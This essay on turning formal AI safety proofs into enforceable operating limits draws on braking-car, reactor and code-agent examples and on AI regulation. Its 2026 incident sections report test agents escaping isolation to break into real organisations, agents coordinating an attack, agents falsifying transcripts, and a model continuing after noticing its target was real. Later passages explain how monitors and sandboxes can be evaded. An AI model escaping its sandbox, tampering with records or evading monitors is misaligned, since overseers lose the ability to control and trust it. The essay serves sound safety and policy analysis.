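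A monitor can also check the controller's decisions before the car acts on them. If the gap is 42 metres and the controller issues a command to accelerate, the monitor blocks it and applies the brakes. The controller could be an unverified neural network, because the proof depends only on the monitor, the brakes and the model of the car's motion. A bad controller would trigger constant interventions and make the ride unpleasant, but it could not make the car accelerate when the gap was too small. Simplex, an earlier design from 1998, also puts a monitor between an untrusted controller and the machine. ModelPlex adds a proof that the monitor is correct and also checks the physical part of the model.

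This arrangement is attractive for AI because it does not require anyone to understand the AI system. The revised ARIA programme has a similar goal of certifying a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller as one system. Its goals also include monitors that compare incoming observations with the mathematical model and alert people to any mismatch that might affect safety.

### What a monitor can and cannot observe

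The monitor can block a bad command before it takes effect, but it can detect weak brakes only after the car has started braking. In the wet-road example, the car is about 37 metres from the obstacle after two cycles of braking. By then the monitor has detected that the assumption is false, but the brakes are already fully on and the car will still crash.

A useful warning has to come earlier. Gentle braking does not provide one, because a car slowing at 1 metre per second squared behaves the same on wet and dry roads. Reduced braking capacity can stay hidden until the car brakes hard, just as a fault in a standby pump can stay hidden until someone runs it. The car could periodically test hard braking on an empty stretch of road, or use indirect evidence such as a rain sensor. If it detects in time that B has fallen to 3, it can slow to 15.5 metres per second, at which a gap of 42.8 metres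 is safe again.

| Assumption in the car example | What a monitor can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The controller decides every 0.1 seconds | A late decision | A fault that disables the monitor too |
| Distance readings are accurate | Sudden jumps and impossible values | A reading that is always 5 metres too long |
| The obstacle is stationary and the brakes deliver 5 | An obstacle that starts to move, and weak braking once the brakes are on | An obstacle that no sensor picks up, and weak brakes before the car uses them |
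| Avoiding the obstacle is what matters | Whether the car is avoiding it | A driver behind who cannot stop in time |

The constant distance error is easy to overlook because the readings still change as the model predicts. When the car moves 2 metres forward, the reading falls by 2 metres, even if every reading is 5 metres too high. The car then starts braking 5 metres too late. Only an independent measurement would reveal the error. A monitor designed for uncertain readings doesn't solve this, because it relies on the error staying within a stated bound.

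A monitor's usefulness also depends on how much the model rules out. If the model allows braking anywhere between 1 and 8, a wet road will never trigger an alarm, but the proof must assume braking of 1 and require a gap of 206 metres. A narrower range lets the car drive closer but causes more alarms over harmless variations.

The last row of the table is the most serious limit for general-purpose AI. A monitor checks the system against a model and a specification, so it can't tell whether the specification itself is right. In the DNA example, it could confirm that the screening system accepted only sequences whose calculated risk was low. But if the model is wrong about what makes a sequence dangerous, accepting a dangerous one will look correct until someone studies the molecule itself or is harmed by it. A chatbot's advice might cause harm weeks after the conversation, where no monitor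 can observe it.

### Isolation failures in 2026

In July 2026 two AI companies disclosed that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of hacking ability. None of these systems had a formal guarantee, but their developers had relied on the assumption that the system under test could not reach anything outside the test. A formal proof could easily rest on the same assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues rely on a version of it when they propose training an AI system to find proofs while letting it interact only with a proof checker. They argue that the system would then never be exposed to actions that could meaningfully affect the real world.

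At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the assumption was false from the start. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to break into fictional organisations. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment. In six runs, Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations.

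Each company could have thought the other was responsible for the connection, and neither knew it was open. The earliest incident took place in April, but Anthropic found it only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure of a similar case prompted it to review 141,006 past test runs. The two affected organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed anything either.

The records already contained evidence of the problem, because in several runs the model's written reasoning included the observation that its target seemed to be real. One model continued anyway, another went back to reasoning that it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Spot checks would probably have missed the break-ins, since they occurred in only six of the 141,006 runs. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including one. Testing the network connection before the exercises began would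 have been a much more direct check, and Anthropic lists it among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

At OpenAI, the isolation was a real barrier, but the AI agents got through it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that agents in a test reached the internet and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July. The accompanying technical report shows that OpenAI had signs of trouble well before the break-in.

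| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI could see | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission | Leaders of the July response did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents misusing an internal service during a test | Staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4 to 5 July | Agent activity put the service out of action, and staff found that it had been compromised | OpenAI took the service offline and added protections, then resumed tests on 7 July |
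| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer concerned about its own data |
| 19 to 20 July | Another alert revealed unusual activity on OpenAI's systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected its agents to the break-in |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised this as a failure to act on several warnings. That seems fair, though OpenAI had responded to the July outage and believed its repairs were enough to restart the tests. Its monitoring detected some of the problem, but OpenAI lacked a reliable link between evidence that isolation had failed and a decision to stop. Hugging Face then discovered the break-in on its own systems before OpenAI realised its agents were responsible.

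The companies also ran these tests with fewer safeguards than the public versions of the models have, to measure what the models could do without them. This made isolation more important, since it had to replace the protections they had switched off. Both companies say their normal safeguards would have caught or blocked this behaviour.

The agents' own behaviour can make this assumption fail. Rain wets a road regardless of how good a car's brakes are, but an agent that is stuck on a task may search for any route to an answer, including one out of the test. The (1 − p)ⁿ bound needs an upper limit on the probability that the model is wrong at each step. A record of earlier agents that stayed inside the test is poor evidence for that limit if the next agent is better at finding weaknesses.

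Agents can also interfere with the evidence. OpenAI had intended to isolate these agents from one another and from the internet. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. Agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Relying on a monitor that reads such transcripts therefore requires the further assumption that the agent cannot alter them.

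METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. They did not examine how the company had investigated the incident or check the claims in its report, so the published account of who saw which warning comes mainly from OpenAI. METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations into the worst cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents did something their users did not want, escaped from a test or fabricated results.

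## Could a regulator hold an AI deployment to its stated assumptions?

When OpenAI's agents misused an internal service during a test in June 2026, staff had to decide on the spot whether to continue. A reactor crew that finds a broken emergency pump has much less to decide, because the plant's licence already specifies the required action and its deadline.

To treat a formal guarantee for an AI system the same way, a regulator would need the developer to state each assumption of the proof, measure whether it holds, obey a limit based on it, and report when it fails. Several rules and proposals already do part of this.

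### Vehicle permits in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses self-driving cars. It adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. The DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to state the operational design domain of its cars and certify that they cannot drive themselves outside it. The manufacturer must also list conditions in which the cars cannot drive themselves reliably, such as fog, black ice or wet roads, and describe how a car reacts to them. Typically, the car moves out of traffic and stops, which engineers call reaching a minimal risk condition.

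Before applying, the manufacturer must test most types of car for at least 50,000 miles throughout the domain, and its application must describe a safety case. Changing certain operating parameters later is close to a licence amendment, because the manufacturer must submit an updated safety case and usually drive another 25,000 test miles.

However, the rules do not require manufacturers to state the quantities on which a proof would depend. A manufacturer can exclude wet roads without stating how much braking its controller assumes. Weather is only a rough guide to braking, because a dry road covered in gravel can be slippery. A car could therefore stay within its permitted domain while an assumption of its braking proof was false, much as a reactor can comply with a nonconservative specification.

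Manufacturers must also report certain failures of the driving system. Inside Global Tech reports that since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to respond.

The DMV can take a permit away, as it did with the driverless taxi company Cruise. On 2 October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her still underneath. The regulations at the time normally required 30 days' written notice of a suspension (California Code of Regulations, *Suspension or Revocation of Permit*). But the DMV could act at once against an unreasonable risk, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits immediately and indefinitely (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023).

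In its suspension order, the California DMV cited the risk to the public and found that Cruise had failed to disclose the car's second movement at a meeting the day after the collision. The suspension did not depend on the car having left its permitted domain. So the regulator had to judge from one injury whether the whole fleet was safe, and at first it had an incomplete account. A technical specification is meant to require action earlier, when an assumption fails but before anyone is hurt.

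### Indicators, codes and company rules

UL 4600, a voluntary American safety standard for autonomous products, includes a kind of measurement that the California permit lacks, called a safety performance indicator. Each indicator has a threshold and is tied to a claim in the safety case. For example, a company might claim that its cars always leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres of room. If its records show cars passing closer than that, the claim is false even if no cyclist has been hurt.

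*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes using such indicators for the most capable general-purpose AI models. The proposed system would help developers find the parts of a safety case that new evidence has undermined, so they could revise the argument during the model's life. This could catch a false assumption sooner than an annual review would. Developers would still need a rule for what the model may do during the revision.

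The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) requires developers that sign its safety and security chapter to explain in a report to the EU's AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable. The report must also name the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions arises, the developer must update the report. But the Code does not specify, for each condition, a test or a fixed number of hours within which the developer must restrict the model.

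California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The state can therefore enforce the limits, but the company still controls what they are. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under both this law and the EU's AI Act, and the company expects to update it as its own processes and the legal requirements change.

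Developers in California must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will set a limit of 72 hours. These laws mostly concern actual harm or a serious loss of control. If a firewall that a safety case relied on was left open for a month and no agent used it, the developer would probably have nothing to report. A reactor licensee would have to report the equivalent, because operating in a prohibited condition is reportable even if it causes no harm. California's law does not require an outside audit, although developers must describe how they use outside evaluators.

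OpenAI has gone further in its own rules. After the Hugging Face break-in, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger monitoring during training. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff alerted to a likely violation of a critical security boundary have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. This rule sets a required action and a completion time, but OpenAI wrote it and can change it.

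In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that structured safety documents "should be required" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model improves by receiving rewards for its actions. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

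*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language report by Bu, describes how the documents would work. A member of another team writes a dissent identifying weaknesses in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, OpenAI must activate a plan to pause every affected run. If nobody acknowledges an alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI would also publish its findings after investigating a serious incident.

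Those guidelines cover training but not deployment (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure they would be enough but thought fully implementing them would be a very large improvement. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review before each new stage (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

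| Rule or proposal | Are assumptions stated? | Does anyone measure them? | Are they binding? | Must failures be reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California vehicle permit | Yes, as a driving domain and a list of conditions | In part | Yes | System failures and collisions |
| UL 4600 | Yes, as claims in a safety case | Yes, with indicators | Only if a law or contract adopts it | Not to a regulator under the standard alone |
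| EU Code of Practice | Yes, as conditions that would defeat the justification | Mostly left to the developer | Signatories commit to follow the Code | Serious incidents and updated model reports |
| California's frontier AI law | As far as the developer's framework states them | Mostly left to the developer | Yes, but the developer can revise them | Critical safety incidents |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | Yes, in the safety case | Yes, with monitors and security tests | Only under company rules | The company would publish findings after serious incidents |

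Dalrymple and colleagues' plan for time-limited deployments, with a monitor and a backup, also comes close. But none of these proposals includes a licence that gives each assumption of a formal guarantee its own limit, test, required action and deadline.

### Draft specifications for a braking controller

The earlier braking example shows what such a licence might contain. The car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and its proof requires a gap of 42.8 metres if the brakes can slow it by at least B = 5 metres per second squared. The following specifications are illustrative, and no regulator has adopted them.

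| Category | Illustrative specification |
|---|---|
| Safety limit | The gap may not be smaller than the stopping distance with B = 5, which is 40 metres at 20 metres per second |
| Automatic setting | A separate device applies full braking when the measured gap falls to 44 metres at that speed |
| LCO | The car can brake at 5 or more whenever it is driving itself |
| Surveillance requirement | The car tests its braking at the start of a trip, when rain begins, and when the road surface changes |
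| Required action | If B is between 3 and 5, the car uses the safe gap for B = 3. At a gap of 42.8 metres, its speed may be at most about 15.5 metres per second. If B is below 3, it leaves traffic and stops |
| Completion time | The car starts slowing within 2 seconds and reaches the lower speed within 5 |
| Report | The operator reports a crossed safety limit within 24 hours, and a missed completion time within 60 days |

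The automatic setting has to allow for instrument error. Suppose the speed reading may be 0.15 metres per second too low and the distance reading half a metre too long. The true speed could then be 20.15 metres per second, which needs a gap of 43.4 metres. Adding the half metre gives 43.9, so the setting is 44 metres.

The friction test needs a similar allowance. The car brakes hard for one second on a clear stretch and compares its speed before and after. The two readings together may be off by 0.3, so the car should pass only if it measures at least 5.3. A half-second test would be gentler on the passengers, but the pass mark would need to rise to 5.6.

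Even a careful test measures grip only on the stretch of road where the car does it, and grip can change within a few metres. The car can repeat the test after rain starts, much as a reactor crew takes an extra boron sample when the water level rises, but it can't test a patch of ice that it hasn't reached. When the temperature is near freezing, the specifications would have to assume much weaker braking or keep the car off the road.

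The required action also has to start early. Slowing from 20 to 15.5 metres per second with B = 3 takes 1.5 seconds and about 27 metres. The car must therefore start slowing about 69 metres from the obstacle to have 42.8 metres left at the lower speed. In practice, it must slow down as soon as it finds a slippery road, even if nothing is ahead.

Suppose the car's sensors detect an obstacle 150 metres away. At 20 metres per second, B = 3 requires a gap of 70 metres, so the car can travel another 80 metres, which takes 4 seconds, before the gap falls to that limit. Starting to brake within 2 seconds leaves a margin, even if the car brakes gently.

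This completion time is much shorter than the 72 hours for a reactor pump, mainly because the dangerous event is much more common. Suppose a pipe break that needs the missing equipment happens once in 10,000 years. If the regulator accepts a one-in-a-million chance of a break during the repair, the plant may run without the equipment for 0.01 years, or 3.65 days. Suppose a car on a slippery road meets an obstacle too close to avoid once in 1,000 hours. If the regulator accepts the same chance, the car may continue for 0.001 hours, or 3.6 seconds.

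Both rates are invented, but the comparison suggests that many AI specifications would require action before a person could respond. The operator would have to automate that action, as the Chernobyl designers should have done for the reactivity margin.

### Draft specifications for a software agent

In another hypothetical example, an agent repairs a company's code on a closed network. Its developer has proved that a job of 1,000 steps has at least a 99.9% chance of changing nothing outside a list of approved machines. The proof assumes that the network is isolated, that the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are the ones the developer verified, and that the world model is wrong at no more than one step in a million.

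| Assumption | LCO and test | Required action and completion time | Where no measurement exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | No route to an unapproved machine. A program tries known routes every hour, and a strong AI model searches for new ones every week | Block the route at once and stop the model's output within a minute. Restart only after finding the cause | Routes that neither tester has found |
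| Fixed weights | The weights, instructions and tools match the verified versions. The operator checks them at each start and every hour | Stop new actions at once and restore the verified version within 10 minutes | How notes saved from earlier jobs will affect the agent's behaviour |
| Accurate world model | No more than one wrong prediction in a million steps. A monitor compares predicted and actual changes on the approved machines | Move to a simpler backup at once and re-evaluate the proof within seven days | Effects outside the machines that the monitor can see |

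The safety limit would prohibit the agent from changing anything on an unapproved machine. A network gateway would enforce this automatically by refusing connections to such machines, and the operator would have to report any successful connection within an hour. The operator would also have to report any period when a route to an unapproved machine was open, even if the agent never used it.

The weights are the easiest to check. A computer can calculate a short cryptographic fingerprint of a file, and changing even one weight will almost certainly change the fingerprint. But someone also has to confirm that the fingerprint came from the model that is running. The agent's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same, for example when it reads instructions that an earlier agent left in a shared file. The LCO could forbid such files, but then the agent might be much less useful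 on long jobs.

For the world model, there is a nuclear precedent in the LCO that compares a core's measured reactivity with the engineers' prediction. The agent's limit is much stricter. If a monitor checks n independent steps and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about

3/n

A test must check about 3 million steps without finding an error to support an error rate of one in a million. At ten steps a second, this takes about three and a half days. Such a test is practical for changes to files, because a computer can compare them exactly. It can't show whether the new code will harm someone next year, so a proof that depends on that prediction has an assumption with no usable limiting condition for operation (LCO).

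Isolation raises a different problem, because an agent may repeatedly try to get past the boundary. Suppose a hole in the network opens once in 1,000 hours, at a random moment, and an hourly test always finds it. The hole is then open and undiscovered about 0.05% of the time. That would be a good result for a standby pump, because harm would also require an accident during the same short period. But an agent that is stuck on a task may try the boundary every minute, making about 30 attempts before the average hole is found, so almost every hole could lead to an escape. Multiplying the probability of a fault by an independent accident rate, as engineers do for a pump, would therefore badly underestimate the risk.

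Tests of isolation also depend on what the testers think of trying. OpenAI disclosed in November that a model in training had gained limited internet access on 20 September 2026 through a fault in the settings of DNS, the system that looks up network addresses. An hourly test that tried only ordinary web connections could have missed that route. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet from inside its research systems. That is a much better surveillance test, although a pass is reliable only if the testers are at least as resourceful as the agent.

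### Assumptions without a measurement

The blanks in these drafts support a common criticism of formal guarantees. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to simplified models of the world, and that we should not expect strong guarantees about what an AI system does in the real world. He also doubts that people could collect accurate enough data on starting conditions and keep it up to date. Anthropic has likewise called it "probably infeasible" to guarantee an AI system's real-world safety mathematically. In its 2024 sketches of safety cases, it aims for a clear argument that people can check, ideally with a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

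Reactor engineers face a milder version of this problem with the moderator temperature coefficient, and they handle it by using values at the unfavourable ends of the coefficient's range. A car designer can similarly assume a low value of B. An assumption can become an operating limit only if someone can measure it or choose a safely pessimistic value for it.

Dalrymple and colleagues would answer Dickson partly by including uncertainty in the world model. This helps when the range of possible values is known, as with the grip of tyres on a wet road, but not when nobody can list the ways advice might harm a person, because then nobody knows how wide to make the range. In that case, Dickson's objection succeeds, and the regulator should give the guarantee no credit for that use. The developer might still argue for deployment on other grounds, but couldn't claim that the proof covered that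 use.

### No agreed set of accidents

General-purpose AI has no equivalent of a reactor's list of design basis accidents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, then used what it had learned to write new tests.

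The list of assumptions in nuclear safety analyses was never complete either. Sump debris and control room fires both mattered more than the original analyses suggested, and engineers added to their calculations as they learned. But they were analyzing one kind of machine with one main job, while a general-purpose model may do tasks as different as writing software and giving medical advice.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has assessed nuclear plants, argues that AI developers have adopted the vocabulary of safety engineering without its methods. She proposes giving AI systems an operational design domain like that of a self-driving car. Without a defined use, an assessor can't say which failures are hazards or how serious they would be.

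This is a good reason to license a particular deployment instead of a model. The definition of a safety case already allows for that. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes one as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". The code-repair agent's list of accidents could include deleted files, leaked passwords and malicious instructions hidden in a document, and its regulator could add to the list after each incident.

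The drawback is that a developer couldn't use one licence for every purpose. The rules would also have to specify who held the licence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) directs its proposal at the companies that develop frontier systems and leaves out the businesses that build products on them. But the product company may be the one that connects an agent to the internet or gives it access to a payroll. A nuclear licensee runs the plant, so the equivalent AI licensee would often be the company running the deployment. That company would need contractual rights to information from the model's developer, because it couldn't check the weights or the training itself.

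### Stopping without causing an accident

Many nuclear technical specifications ultimately require the operator to shut down the reactor, but shutting down an AI system can itself cause harm. A self-driving car can't safely switch off in the fast lane, an agent stopped halfway through changing a database may leave it unusable, and a hospital may depend on the AI service being shut down.

A reactor core still needs cooling after shutdown, so engineers had to design and test a safe state. California's vehicle rules similarly require a manufacturer to explain how a car will come to a controlled stop. For the code-repair agent, a safe state might mean finishing or reversing one database change, then refusing all further actions.

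OpenAI's Control Room, introduced in November 2026, lets an operator stop an agent without relying on the agent's own program. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. The computers that run the model check whether the job still has permission before producing more output. If Control Room fails, they refuse all requests.

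CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives an instruction to stop. Finding the problem and deciding to act take extra time. The rest of the job's software may also keep running, though it can get no more output from the model. OpenAI had not published independent test results or said how often it used the system. An inspector would need both, because a stop command, like other emergency equipment, may fail unnoticed until someone uses it.

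If no backup can take over safely, the regulator should not let the deployment become essential. This is harsh on useful services, but otherwise nobody will dare enforce the limit. The company also has to be able to withstand a stop. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after the September escape, and it later said that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. No customers depended on those models yet. The pressure to keep a deployed system running would be greater, which is a reason to agree the shutdown conditions before it goes on sale.

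### An agent that can affect its monitor

METR found that agents in the Hugging Face case had tried to alter their test records, which a broken pump can't do. This difference from a reactor is more fundamental than the missing list of accidents, because it undermines the evidence used to enforce every other limit.

Keeping the monitor outside each research job's code, as Control Room is, can provide some protection. OpenAI's September guidelines also call for storing transcripts in a form that agents can't change. The company's monitoring includes programs that examine the model's internal activity, so it doesn't depend entirely on what the agent writes. A separate LCO could require that the agent have no password or network route that lets it change the monitor or its records.

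The operator should then test the monitor with planted violations. If it detects 59 in a row, there is 95% confidence that it detects at least 95% of violations like those:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049

Nuclear analysts use the same calculation when they run 59 randomly varied accident simulations and take the worst result as a limit. But the words "like those" matter much more for an agent. A new model may disguise its actions in a way no tester has planted, or it may recognise the test and behave differently, and the 95% figure would then not apply.

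Isolation and monitoring can compensate for each other's weaknesses, but only if the same failure can't defeat both. If an agent that escapes its sandbox (the closed environment in which it runs) can also switch off the monitor, the operator effectively has only one protection. OpenAI said in November that the Hugging Face incident had shown why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It also replayed the recorded activity through its new monitors, which raised an alert more than a day before the point where the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, though a replay can't show what the agents would have done if they had known about the new monitors.

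This objection has no good reply yet for agents that are better at finding weaknesses than their testers. A regulator could limit deployments to agents whose abilities the monitor has been tested against. It would then need a reliable way to tell when a new model's abilities went beyond those covered by the tests.

### Models that change every few weeks

A US reactor licence amendment can take about a year, and a developer may update its model several times in that period. If every update needed an amendment, developers would either stop improving their models or move to places without the rule. Some of the delayed updates would fix security flaws, so the delay could be dangerous.

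For some guarantees, an update need not affect the proof. The maker of the braking car can replace the neural network that steers it without changing any numbers in the specifications. This is an important advantage of building the guarantee around a separate monitor, and it also encourages developers to keep the licensed assumptions few and simple.

The software agent is harder to hold to its assumptions because one of them is that its weights stay fixed. But a licence can specify a method instead of a value, as US nuclear plant licences do for some test intervals. The licence could let the developer install a new model after checking 3 million steps, repeating the test with the 59 planted violations and finding no new route out of the network. The developer would still need approval for a change that weakened a limit or added a tool. Section 50.59 similarly separates changes a licensee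 can make itself from those the NRC must approve.

Someone also has to decide when a model has changed so much that the old evidence no longer applies. OpenAI proposed in late 2026 that companies prove they have sufficient safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability threshold. It suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

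Perplexity has the advantage of being a number, but it is a poor basis for a licence by itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores from different laboratories are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its published scores with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. An operator could also make an agent much more dangerous by giving it a new tool, without changing its perplexity.

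### Who could write and enforce the limits

The United States has no licence for general-purpose AI that a regulator could attach specifications to. OpenAI's proposal for capability thresholds left open how anyone would enforce them and what role governments would play. California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but this power doesn't give the state a list of approved assumptions to inspect.

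Governments could start without a new licensing law. California already licenses self-driving cars, and could ask manufacturers that rely on a braking proof to state the minimum value of B. A government department buying the code-repair agent could write both draft tables into its contract. The contract would bind only the supplier, and a court might not award damages until long after an accident, even though the agent had needed to be stopped within a minute. But the contract would produce evidence about which limits work before a legislature had to choose them for everybody.

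The remaining difficulty is that a regulator would need people who understand the proof, know how an agent might attack its monitor and can recognise a missing assumption. Such people are scarce, and AI companies can usually pay them more than a government agency can. The DMV's rules let it consult outside experts when it reviews a safety case, which helps if those experts have no financial tie to the applicant.

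Specifications could make the shortage less severe. Approving a limit of B = 5 requires someone who can follow the braking proof, but people without that skill could check a car's friction records against the limit. Regulators could also share the work of writing limits. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. It could publish standard specifications for common kinds of agent, as the NRC does for each manufacturer's reactors.

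An industry body would know the systems well, but its members would benefit from loose limits. In nuclear power, an industry institute writes much of the guidance, and the NRC decides whether to accept it. For that arrangement to work with AI, the regulator would need enough knowledge to reject a poor draft, and the legal power to keep a system out of use until its developer produced a better draft.
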